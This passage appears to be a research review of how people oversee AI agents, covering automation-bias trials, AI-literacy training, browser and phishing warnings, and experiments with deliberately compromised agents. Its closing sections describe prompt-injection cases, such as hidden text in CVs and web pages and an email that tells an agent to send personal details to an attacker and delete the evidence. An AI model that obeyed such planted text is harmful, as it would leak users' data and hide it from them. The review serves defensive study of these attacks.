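*Who Does What?* (2026), an analysis of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites research in which forced reflection made automation bias worse. It also cites "alert fatigue" among physicians. Most of these experiments last a single session, so they cannot show whether people start to click through the questions after a month.

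Welzel and Vincent tried a gentler approach, a writing tool that shows users how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. It seemed to make the four people who tried it more aware of what they were reusing. The result justifies a proper trial, but four people are too few to support a conclusion.

### Payment and feedback

People in an experiment might accept an AI's wrong answers because mistakes have no consequences for them. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this in three studies by paying some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one, with no deduction for unanswered questions. With AI available, payment raised accuracy from 10% to 17% in one study, from 11% to 16% in another and from 7% to 14% in the third. In the two studies where people had to request the AI's advice, payment also made them request it less often.

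The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that payment raised accuracy from 9% to 16%. However, the 9% is an average over three studies, and the 16% comes from only one of them. The unpaid group in that study scored 11%, so the gain was 5 points.

Payment also did little to get participants with AI to say "I don't know" more often. In the same study, paid participants with AI declined to answer 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for those without it. Under the payment rule, participants with AI would have lost about 6 cents per question on average, and those without it about half a cent. Leaving every question blank would have cost them nothing. Larger sums might have more effect, and Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether teaching people how models fail would help.

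Shaw and Nave ran an experiment with 450 people in which one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. In a separate experiment with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds for each question. The table shows these results alongside the call for scepticism.

| What the researchers changed | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
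| Call for scepticism added (Peters and Scharlau) | 46% → 44% | 14% → 15% |
| 30-second limit added (Shaw and Nave) | 75% → 72% | 20% → 33% |
| Payment and feedback added (Shaw and Nave) | 80% → 58% | 12% → 8% |

The figures can be compared within a row but not between studies, because Shaw and Nave counted only questions on which people consulted the chatbot. Under the time limit, people rejected more of the right advice, or perhaps ran out of time to use it, but they did not become more gullible. The study found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well they told right advice from wrong.

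Payment and feedback together reduced both kinds of error, which means people became better at telling good advice from bad. But they still followed more than half of the wrong advice. They got 45.5% of the questions right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of money and feedback on the improvement. Feedback probably mattered a good deal, because it soon revealed that this chatbot was often wrong. Payment alone had a modest effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' studies, though those used different questions and smaller sums.

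### From answers to actions

These experiments are most relevant to an agent that shows its user its work and waits for a response. The user can check a drafted email or a completed booking form for mistakes, much as the participants did. The findings suggest that many users will accept a mistake, and that a general warning will help mainly when the mistake is easy to see.

If the agent has already sent the email, even good judgement from the user comes too late. In the inbox example, the agent sends the tax documents before the user sees the summary. Links to the original emails would not help, since the summary is accurate, and the user would have no sign of the theft until it came to light some other way.

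Reviewing a plan in advance, as Ghosh and colleagues' participants did, would not necessarily reveal the theft either. The agent would plan to read and summarise the unread messages, as the user asked. The attacker's instructions reach the agent only when it opens the mail, after the user has approved the plan. To catch the theft, the user would have to see the new step, and the address the documents were going to, before the agent carried it out.

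A model's stated uncertainty is also less useful against an attacker than against ordinary errors, because a model that treats the attacker's planted text as its user's request may have no uncertainty to express.

Attacks are also far rarer than the mistakes in these experiments, where at least a tenth of the advice was wrong, and sometimes nearly all of it. Peters and Scharlau's participants reported no clear loss of trust when accuracy fell from 90% to 75%. A single hijacked action among hundreds of good ones would give a user much less reason for suspicion than that drop did.

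## Training experiments: does teaching people about AI limitations change what they do?

A warning on a screen can help only while the user is looking at it. Training would be more useful if people remembered it when using another system that shows no warning. Marcoccia and colleagues left open whether teaching people how models fail would make them more cautious with AI advice. Other researchers have tested this with a short text, a school workshop, an animation and a role-playing game, with conflicting results.

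### Reading about how ChatGPT fails

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a text on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen read the full text, and the other 17 read only the opening, a general introduction to what ChatGPT is good at. The full text explains that the model predicts the next word, gives tips on writing prompts, and includes screenshots of ChatGPT failing at simple logic and inventing facts. It also warns that ChatGPT sounds confident when it is wrong and may fail at something easy just after explaining something hard. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text.

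The students then worked through eight maths puzzles intended for seventh and eighth graders. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and four of the solutions were wrong. Students could accept ChatGPT's answer, or reject it and solve the puzzle themselves.

| | Read the full text (19) | Read the introduction only (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers adopted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

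Across both groups, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The difference between the groups on right answers is probably not chance, but the difference on wrong answers easily could be. The share of wrong answers adopted and the share of right answers rejected add up to 86% for the students who read the full text and 75% for the others, where 100% would mean no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The text seems to have made students more suspicious of the answers but no better at judging which were right.

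The evidence from 36 students is too weak to support the title. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect on over-reliance from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the text may have helped a good deal or done some harm. Puppart and Aru doubt that a larger study would find a large effect. They excluded five students who had skimmed the full text in under 30 seconds. If anything, this should have favoured the training, because it removed the least careful readers from the trained group only.

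The test also gave students little chance to apply what they had read. The text recommends asking ChatGPT the same question several times, asking for its reasoning and checking facts elsewhere. But students saw only screenshots, so they could not question ChatGPT, and a logic puzzle has no facts to look up. They could still work the puzzle out themselves, but those who had read the full text did not take longer to decide than the others.

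Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts worked better. Morrill and Noetel found in 2023 that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that a note about a model's weaker performance on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Puppart and Aru say that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

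### A workshop with practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop. It began with an explanation of how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can still be incomplete or wrong. Then the pupils practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it on a chatbot, judged the answer, and revised the prompt if necessary.

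Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which they could use or replace with their own. Three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the pupils did not know this. The workshop exercises had not covered these problems.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a weak prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
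| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a weak prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils rejected more of the weak prompts than the other pupils did, but hardly more of the good ones. Their *d′*, the measure of discrimination that Peters and Scharlau also used, was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the other pupils. This difference could be due to chance, so the data do not firmly establish that the workshop pupils had become better at telling weak prompts from good ones.

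The evidence is clearer on how pupils who took the workshop responded to a problem. They asked follow-up questions about twice as often, and they could rewrite a good prompt without getting a worse result, whereas pupils without the workshop tended to do worse when they replaced a good prompt than when they kept it. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop strengthened the link between noticing a problem and acting on it.

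The study has several weaknesses. School timetables determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start, for example in science ability. The researchers also dropped 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, roughly a quarter of those who attended. If these pupils were less able or less interested, leaving them out would make the workshop look more effective than it was. The comparison group had no lesson, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra attention. The test took place only two days after the workshop, so it cannot show whether the habits lasted.

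The outcomes are also narrow. The pupils learned to get better answers out of a chatbot, but the researchers did not test whether they checked facts against other sources. Pupils who ask excellent follow-up questions can still believe false answers that are stated confidently.

### Playing the part of a language model

In *LLMimic*, a game of about 15 minutes, players act as a language model in training. They first predict the next word in a text, then imitate sample answers to questions, and finally choose between two acceptable replies using a score for what people prefer. Some examples deal with manipulation, such as how a model uses emotional appeals.

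In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested the game on 274 US adults. A randomly chosen group played it, and the rest watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that was trying to influence them. It asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to get money from them without stating a cause, or promoted certain hotels on a booking site.

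People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the video group. If half of the video group had been persuaded, for example, about 37% of the players would have been. The result was barely statistically significant, and the true effect could be anywhere from very large to almost zero. Participants also knew they would not lose real money, although the researchers asked them to act as if they would.

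The chatbot persuaded fewer of the players in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may make people more resistant to persuasion in general, even for good causes. The players did show some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, the players gave more to the charity than the video group did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot when it stated no cause ($43 against $61). But these averages come from small subgroups and leave out everyone who refused.

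A short warning can also help people resist persuasion, without a game. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people one short paragraph just before a political conversation with a chatbot. It explained that language models make unintended mistakes, but that someone can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the paragraph cut the change in people's attitudes by about half, or around 2 points on a 100-point scale. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no detectable added benefit. People who read the warning did not report significantly less trust in AI generally.

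The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, but its sample is far larger than Puppart and Aru's. It is good evidence that reading can change how people respond to AI. It cannot show whether they responded more wisely, because the issues had reasonable arguments on both sides and changing one's mind was not necessarily a mistake.

### Deciding what not to ask

People can also protect themselves by not using AI for certain tasks, which does not require them to spot errors. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on about 600 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some watched an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, some saw a set of images, and a control group saw neither. All participants rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT about various health problems.

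For the riskier problems, average intention on a five-point scale was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. For the less risky problems, the lessons made no difference. People therefore seem to have learned to distinguish between the two kinds of problem, which is more useful than general wariness.

But Ayre and colleagues measured intentions, not behavior. Someone who has just watched an animation about risky questions knows which answer sounds sensible, and may still ask ChatGPT about chest pain later.

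A rule about what to withhold from an AI system would also suit agents, and many practitioners already say they would never give an agent access to their email. No trial has tested whether people can be taught to adopt such a rule and follow it even when giving the agent access would save them an hour.

### What people do after a longer course

Records of what people did after a course are harder to fake than stated intentions. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, studied 87 university educators on an online course designed to take nine weeks, at about four hours a week. The first two of its four modules covered AI's limitations, prompt writing and ways to evaluate AI answers. The educators then built chatbots for their own work by writing instructions for a language model. The researchers analysed the 214 chatbots and 1,740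 conversations with them, recorded over a year and a half.

The educators left the template unedited for 27 chatbots. The instructions for the other 187 all specified something the chatbot should do, but only 9.6% addressed invented facts and 1.6% addressed confidentiality. The educators' tests covered routine use and missed 74% of later adversarial use.

Participants applied some of what the course taught. Around 90% of the chatbots had a defined role and some background about the users, and the course's template had a slot for each. Only 2% had an instruction to reason step by step, which the course taught but left out of the template. People seem to have been more likely to apply a lesson when the template reminded them of it as they worked.

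The study by Xiao and colleagues describes what trained educators did, but it had no control group, so it can't show how much of that was due to the training. Educators who didn't take the course might have done just as badly, or worse.

### Why the results differ

In some of these trials, blanket suspicion could pass for better judgement.

| Trial | Lesson | Time | What the researchers measured | Would the test expose blanket suspicion? |
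|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Text on how ChatGPT works and fails | 4 minutes | Adopting wrong and right answers | Yes |
| Clerc and colleagues | Explanation and group practice | 2 hours | Accepting prompts, asking follow-up questions | Yes, through the good prompts |
| Fan and colleagues | Role-playing game | 15 minutes | Giving in to a chatbot's persuasion | Partly, through the charity appeal |
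| Orchinik and Rand | Warning paragraph | Under a minute to read | Change in political attitudes | No |
| Ayre and colleagues | Animation or images | Brief | Intention to ask health questions | Yes, through the low-risk questions |

The Estonian students who read the full text adopted 56% of ChatGPT's answers, right and wrong combined, compared with 68% in the other group. If Puppart and Aru had recorded only how often the students followed ChatGPT, the text would have seemed to work. In the persuasion trials, giving in less often counts as success, so some of their benefit may come from the same general suspicion. General suspicion cannot explain every positive result, because the Australian adults became more cautious only about the riskier questions.

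The outcomes also require different abilities. Students had to work out that a puzzle solution was wrong before they could reject it, but people can refuse a request for money or ask a chatbot another question without that skill. Similarly, Vicente and Matute's warning about AI errors worked on a task where people could easily see the right answer themselves.

The warning paragraph and the earlier texts that Puppart and Aru cite are evidence that reading can work. No trial here gave one group material to read and another group the same material to practise, so these trials cannot show whether practice works better. Fan and colleagues' role-playing game differed from the video in both content and format, so they cannot tell which of the two mattered.

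Teaching procedures may be more useful than teaching facts. The French pupils learned a routine for judging and revising prompts, then took a test that let them use it. The Estonian text also contained procedures, but its readers couldn't use most of them on the test. But the role-playing game mainly taught facts about how developers train a model, and its players still resisted persuasion better. A trial that taught facts to one group and procedures to another could settle the question, but none of these studies did that.

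The trials also differ in participants' ages, lesson length and the delay before the test. Most tested people in the same session as the lesson. The French workshop had the longest delay, at two days.

### Knowing more and doing better

The trials offer little evidence that people who learn more about AI behave more safely, as they should if training works by giving people knowledge. The Estonian students who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they were no better at sorting its answers. In the role-playing trial, people's ratings of their own AI literacy rose, but the increase did not explain why they resisted persuasion. The French pupils' questionnaire scores on AI and on awareness of their own thinking did not predict how they used the chatbot.

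These measures are all self-reported, so actual knowledge could still matter. Jacobs and colleagues, cited by Puppart and Aru, found that clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment in line with an AI's recommendation than those who knew it very well. But the knowledgeable clinicians may have differed in other ways, and agreeing with a recommendation is not always a mistake.

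Knowledge may also bring overconfidence. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes and colleagues at Aalto University found that people with higher AI literacy overestimated their performance with AI more. The study measured literacy but did not teach it, so it cannot show that a course would make people overconfident. Still, the finding is a reason to be wary of judging a course by how capable people feel at the end.

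### Teaching people about prompt injection

No published trial appears to have taught people about prompt injection and then measured what they did with an agent. Courses and games on the subject exist, but their evaluations either rely on what participants say or measure something other than how they use an agent.

Lakera, a security company, offers workshops based on its game Gandalf, in which players try to get past an AI character's defences by talking to it. It promotes the workshops partly as a way for companies to meet legal duties to train staff. *Gandalf the Red* used the game to study attacks and test defences. GitHub's *A free hands-on course on AI security* has developers attack a language model and then fix the weakness. More than 10,000 developers had played earlier versions of the course's game, but that figure only measures popularity.

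*Prompt Override*, by Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis, describes a game in which players edit parts of a model's standing instructions to get round its hidden rules. If a rule forbids setting a password directly, for instance, a player might write that all users share an existing password. The paper doesn't test what players learn. *Cracking Aegis* (2025) reports a small user study in which 22 people played an attacker trying to extract private information from an AI system. Players said afterwards that they were more careful with their own data. In *Are You Sure?*, over 90% of those who noticed a simulated attack said they would be more cautious in future. Neither study checked whether participants' behaviour changed.

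The best behavioural evidence comes from the records of Tensor Trust, an online game that gave players no lessons. Each player protected a virtual bank account by writing instructions for a language model, which was supposed to let in only people with the right access code. Other players tried to trick the model into letting them in. The account's owner could then read the text of every attack and see whether it had worked.

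In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed all 563,349 attack records, including players' tests of their own defences. When the owner of a breached account returned within a week, they changed their defence 78% of the time. After these changes, similar attacks succeeded against them less often, by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders.

Players also learned attacks by losing to them. Within a week, they had used 10% of the attacks that beat them on someone else, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks they had not received. Most players who reused attacks were already active attackers, and the game rewarded attacking. Still, Chen and colleagues suggest that security tools could describe a technique without showing the full text of the attack, and a course could do the same.

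This is evidence that people can learn from seeing an attack succeed, but the players had unusually good conditions for learning. They had chosen to play a game about prompt injection, and those who came back after a breach were probably the keenest. They also found out immediately when an attack had worked, whereas the user in the inbox example sees an accurate summary and has no failure to learn from. Writing a defence is closer to a developer's job than a user's, although users can do something similar when they tell an agent to get their approval before messaging outsiders.

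Most of these games also have the player type the attack directly into the system. Someone could become very good at this and still not expect an attack to arrive in an email that their own agent reads. General lessons about AI errors don't prepare people for this either. The Estonian text covers invented facts, faulty logic and bias, but does not mention that text from a third party can change what a model does. Orchinik and Rand come closer, with a paragraph telling people that a model may be following someone else's instructions. But their participants could see and judge the chatbot's attempts to persuade them, whereas a hijacked agent may act where its user is not looking.

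In a direct test, researchers would teach a randomly chosen group of participants how planted text can redirect an agent, then give all participants an agent and an inbox containing an attacker's email. They could record what access participants granted, whether they stopped the harmful action and how many legitimate actions they refused. They would also need to repeat the test weeks later, as researchers have done with phishing training, to see whether participants still acted on the lesson.

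## Field studies of earlier security warnings and phishing training

People saw security warnings in browsers, on phones and at work long before they used agents, and researchers have recorded how they responded. Much of this evidence comes from people using their own devices with no experimenter watching, and some of it covers millions of decisions.

### Browser warnings

A website proves its identity to a browser with a digital certificate. If the certificate is faulty, the browser shows a full-page warning, which the user can usually override. Someone may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have let the certificate expire. The browser shows a similar page for sites listed as known sources of malicious software or phishing (messages and sites that pose as someone trustworthy, often to steal passwords).

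In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) counted just over 25 million of these warnings in Chrome and Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013. The table shows the share that users overrode.

| Warning about | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| A faulty certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Laboratory studies had found much higher click-through rates, with 55% to 80% of participants clicking through a slightly older version of the Firefox certificate warning. But experiments can make people look more careless than they are. In one of those studies, over 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

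The accuracy of the warnings probably explains part of the difference between the rows. The list of dangerous sites was hardly ever wrong, while certificate warnings often had a harmless cause. Felt's talk slides, *Improving SSL warnings*, list causes such as a wrong clock on the user's computer, antivirus software and the login page of a public Wi-Fi network. Someone who overrides most certificate warnings may therefore be right most of the time. Akhawe and Felt could not tell which of these warnings concerned real attacks, so the 70.2% does not measure how often users were mistaken.

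The difference between the two browsers is also smaller than it looks. Chrome did not let users override certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, which could account for up to 15 of the 37 points. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to override a warning by default, while Chrome asked again at every visit, so the same choices could produce a higher override rate in Chrome. For example, if someone turns back from one faulty site and continues to another on nine visits, they override one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox and nine of ten (90%) in Chrome.

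Of the people who overrode a certificate warning in Chrome, 47% did so within a second and a half. Those who turned back took longer. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of the warnings. Technical skill didn't seem to make people more careful. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, overrode 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing.

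### A redesign that worked without being understood

Google then tried to improve Chrome's certificate warning, and Felt, Ainslie and colleagues described the results in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). They wanted people to understand the warning or, failing that, to turn back. They removed the technical terms from the text and told users that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords. The new design had a bright blue button for turning back and hid the link for proceeding behind the word "Advanced".

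In June and July 2014, users of Chrome's test releases saw randomly assigned versions of a security warning. With the old text and design, users turned back from 30.9% of the warnings. The new text alone raised this to 32.1%, and the new text and design together raised it to 58.3%. When Google released the new warning to everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

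The new warning text hardly improved understanding. In a survey, people read the text of a warning and chose whether ignoring it while checking their email might give their computer malicious software or let a hacker read their email. The second answer is correct, and 37.7% of people who read the old text chose it, compared with 49.2% of those who read the new text. Guessing would produce about 50%. When asked what data was at risk, most people chose every option, including documents on their own computer, whichever text they had read.

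So a good layout can get people to act safely even when they don't know why the action is safe. But some of the people who turned back were responding to false alarms. Felt and colleagues could not measure whether adherence rose during real attacks, or how many users missed the hidden link or switched to another browser in frustration. They saw no complaints about the link in Chrome's help centre, which is mildly reassuring. Turning back needlessly does little harm on most websites, so the design probably did more good than harm.

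It is less clear whether requiring extra steps to override a warning helps. In 2013, Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to override and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users overrode the warnings more often. Akhawe and Felt suspected that people decide once and then click as many times as they have to. The 2015 paper is more favourable to extra steps and reports a benefit of 2% to 15%, depending on their complexity.

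### Permission requests on phones

Installing a phone app is the closest older equivalent to giving an agent access to one's accounts. In 2011, just before installing an app, Android users saw a list of everything it would be able to access, and they could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied whether users read the list.

In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten had never noticed them. Four in 24 is 17%, close to the survey figure, though with so few people the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 37%. Such close agreement between what people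 say and what they do is unusual. The survey answers may have been more accurate because the researchers asked about one recent installation and listed permissions among several things a person might have looked at, such as screenshots and reviews.

Three of the ten people who knew about the permissions but didn't look at them said they used to. About 90% of apps asked for some permission, so there was almost always something to read. One participant had worried about apps that requested her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped worrying.

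Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what Android permissions meant. To get a question right, they had to tick every correct option and no incorrect one. About half of the answers still included at least one correct option. Some of the confusion came from the permissions screen. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of those asked thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card. Only 35% knew that it let the app place calls.

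Still, a fifth of the 25 laboratory participants could describe a specific time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Twenty-two read other users' reviews, and some had used them to check whether an app's permission requests were reasonable. Felt and colleagues thought that a careful minority might protect everyone else through reviews. That works for an app that thousands of people install, but users have no reviews to consult when an agent asks to send a particular email.

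### How attention fades

People may ignore a warning because they are habituated to it or because they have judged it harmless. Researchers often blame habituation, but in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier studies and found that seven had only inferred it from what people did or said.

The review describes a more direct test by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, who showed people the same message many times in quick succession and then changed its content. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a later experiment, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to about a third.

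Brain scans can also measure habituation, because the brain responds less to a picture it has seen before. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that the response in visual areas dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning. People habituated much less to "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

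Vance and colleagues followed this process over a working week. Fifteen people lay in a scanner for about half an hour on five consecutive days, while a camera tracked their eyes. They saw 260 images a day, including 40 different warnings four times each, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others appeared with an added symbol, on a red background, or with a shaking or growing motion. On the first day, a participant's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on an image, compared with 7.35 on the fifth day. Attention recovered a little overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline, which was slower for the warnings that changed.

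Participants in the scanner made no decisions, so these results concern attention rather than safety. The same researchers therefore ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw an average of just under five permission warnings a day. People heeded the warnings much less over time, but the decline was substantially smaller for those whose warnings changed appearance.

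Seeing five warnings a day was apparently enough to make people heed them less. Chrome's redesigned certificate warning stayed effective for months, but most Chrome users saw at most one such warning a month. Varying the appearance of a frequent warning might keep it effective for longer, though three weeks is too short to know how much longer. It also doesn't help users decide whether a particular request is dangerous.

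### Phishing training at a US health system

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health in 2023. Each employee received one fake email in each of eight months. The researchers randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, employees who clicked got a lesson, and each group got a different kind. The lesson was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and it covered either phishing in general or the email that had just fooled them. In the fifth group, employees who clicked got an ordinary error page.

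Across all the emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the content of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of the staff had clicked at least once.

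The employees also had to take a general security course every year. Those who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. The dates were not randomly assigned, but if the course had worked and then worn off, the recent group should have clicked at least somewhat less often.

Employees completed only 24% of the lessons that appeared, and more than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. People who had completed an interactive lesson later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people who had been shown one and hadn't completed it. The exercise may have taught them something, or conscientious people may have been more likely to finish it. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because finishing a page of text brought no such benefit. That is some evidence for it, but answering every question in an exercise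 takes more commitment than scrolling to the end of a page, so the people who finished the exercises may have differed from those who finished the text.

Ho and colleagues summarise other studies that reached different results. Siadati and colleagues analysed eight months of fake phishing emails at a company with 19,000 employees and concluded that training helped people spot persuasive ones. They had no randomly chosen untrained group, so they estimated the effect with a statistical model. Lain and colleagues randomly assigned training in a 15-month study of 14,000 employees and found that trained employees fell for more of the emails. In a smaller study afterwards, they found a slight benefit from training, but an email warning of consequences for failing future tests worked just as well. This suggests that training helps mostly by reminding employees about phishing, with little benefit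 from its content.

The effects in randomised workplace trials therefore range from a small benefit to a small harm. These trials test training as employers normally deliver it, to busy people who can close the page, so they don't show that an attentive person would learn nothing.

### Why count clicks?

Earlier studies of security training often used quizzes and found better results. People taking a quiz know that some of the messages are fake and look for them. Their scores usually rise after a course, although in several studies the gain disappeared within one to five months. Sending employees a fake email during the working day tests whether they apply what they know without being asked, when they are busy and have no particular reason to be suspicious. Most training trials on AI have not tested this.

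Click rates can still mislead. If a company sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June, its click rate would fall from 31% to 2% even if nobody had learned anything. Only a comparison with untrained people who receive the same emails can rule this out. Ho and colleagues counted every click as a failure, though a person who clicks may still decide not to enter a password. Someone who doesn't click may have recognised the fake, or may not have opened the email. In two of the early months, Microsoft's security software also followed some of the links, and the researchers had to remove those visits from the data.

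Clicks on fake emails also can't measure under-reliance, because an employee who ignored every email about vacation policy, real or fake, would have a perfect record.

### What carries over to agents

Browser warnings about malicious software show that people will usually heed a warning that is rare and almost always right. Most approval prompts are neither rare nor almost always right. A browser warns about a site because it is on a list of dangerous ones, whereas an agent that asks before it sends any email will ask even when nothing is wrong. In this respect, approval prompts are more like Android's permission lists, which most people didn't read.

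Agents' permission requests are also more frequent. An agent may ask several times during one task, while people in the three-week field experiment saw about five warnings a day. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a user who approves everything will be right 999 times, and will learn from each harmless request that reading them isn't worth the time. A third of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had already become less careful with permission requests.

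Users' motives also differ, because a browser warning concerns a stranger's website, and another site will often do. An agent's request comes from a tool the user chose and concerns a job the user wants done. Chrome's bright blue button worked by making it easy to turn back, but a user who declines an agent's request may be left with an unfinished task. A closer equivalent for agents, which none of these studies tested, would be a safe way to continue, such as saving an email as a draft for the user to send later.

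Phishing training applies least to prompt injection because it teaches people to inspect a message for signs such as an odd sender or a suspicious link, and the user in the inbox example never sees the attacker's email. If an approval prompt appears, it may differ from the last twenty only in one address, and most of Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' participants did not immediately notice when a familiar message changed.

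## Experiments with compromised agents: do people notice, and do warnings help?

When an attacker redirects an agent, its user may see only the finished work. So researchers who want to know whether people notice the attack have to give them an agent that is already compromised.

*Are You Sure?* reports the most direct test so far. Li, Dai and colleagues built a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory) and recruited 303 people online to work with agents that the researchers had secretly manipulated. Each person spent about 40 minutes on three of nine tasks, which used realistic material such as a working inbox or a set of CVs.

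| Task | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Writing cover letters | Hidden text in a job advert made the agent write "Universität" for "University" |
| Choosing a job candidate | Invisible text in a CV inflated one applicant's qualifications |
| Writing a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire made the agent report a dangerously high score |
| Judging a candidate's code | A comment in the code misled the agent's assessment |
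| Web research | A web page told the agent to turn off its search tool and invent its sources |
| Adding a software package | A poisoned guide made the agent recommend a malicious package |
| Booking an appointment and a flight | The agent copied details of heart surgery into the flight booking |
| Handling email | A message told the agent to send personal details to the attacker and delete the evidence |
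| Choosing a ride | A tampered tool description made the agent add $10 to a competitor's fare |

The email task closely resembles the inbox example. The flight booking is closer to an ordinary error, because no outsider told the agent to copy the medical details. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which carried out the intended manipulation in 98.9% of trial runs.

Each participant got one of three warnings. Some saw a notice once, at the start. Others saw a small reminder next to every agent reply. The rest got an alert dialog that interrupted their work when the agent produced suspicious output and stayed open until they acknowledged it. For each task, the researchers then asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. Participants who answered "yes" or "unsure" had to describe what they noticed.

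Among people who got the opening notice, 8.6% reported something unusual, compared with 20.0% of those who got the reminder and 25.0% of those who got the alert. The share who correctly described the attack rose from 2.7% with the opening notice to 17.2% with the alert. The paper's headline figure of 2.7% therefore applies to people who got the weakest warning rather than to all 303 participants. Only 24% of the people who got the opening notice noticed it.

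### What the percentages count

Li and colleagues present these rates as shares of people, but the numbers are only possible as shares of task attempts. The text describes groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results table lists 183, 60 and 60. No whole number of people out of 101 or 183 is 8.6%. However, 183 people doing three tasks each make 549 attempts, and 47 of 549 is 8.6%.

| Warning | Noticed something unusual | Attempts this implies |
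|---|---|---|
| Opening notice | 8.6% | 47 of 549 |
| Persistent reminder | 20.0% | 36 of 180 |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 45 of 180 |

Another table in the paper shows that 85 people (28%) noticed something in at least one task. That is still a minority, but a much larger one than you would expect from the 8.6% figure.

The groups had 183, 60 and 60 people, which would almost never happen if each person had been randomly assigned with an equal chance of seeing each warning. The researchers may have filled the groups at different times, in which case the groups could have differed in more than the warning they saw. The difference between the opening notice and the alert is too large to be due to chance. But the difference between the reminder and the alert could be due to chance, so the study does not establish that interrupting people works better than reminding them constantly.

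### What the design leaves open

All nine tasks went wrong, so participants could not raise a false alarm. A warning that made people vaguely uneasy about everything would have increased "unsure" answers, which would have counted as success. The increase in correct descriptions is better evidence, since people can't work out how an attack happened from unease alone. But an alert beside the suspicious output gives them part of the answer.

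Every participant also got some kind of warning, so the 8.6% isn't the rate for people with no warning, and the study can't show whether the opening notice had any effect. It probably had little, given how few people noticed it.

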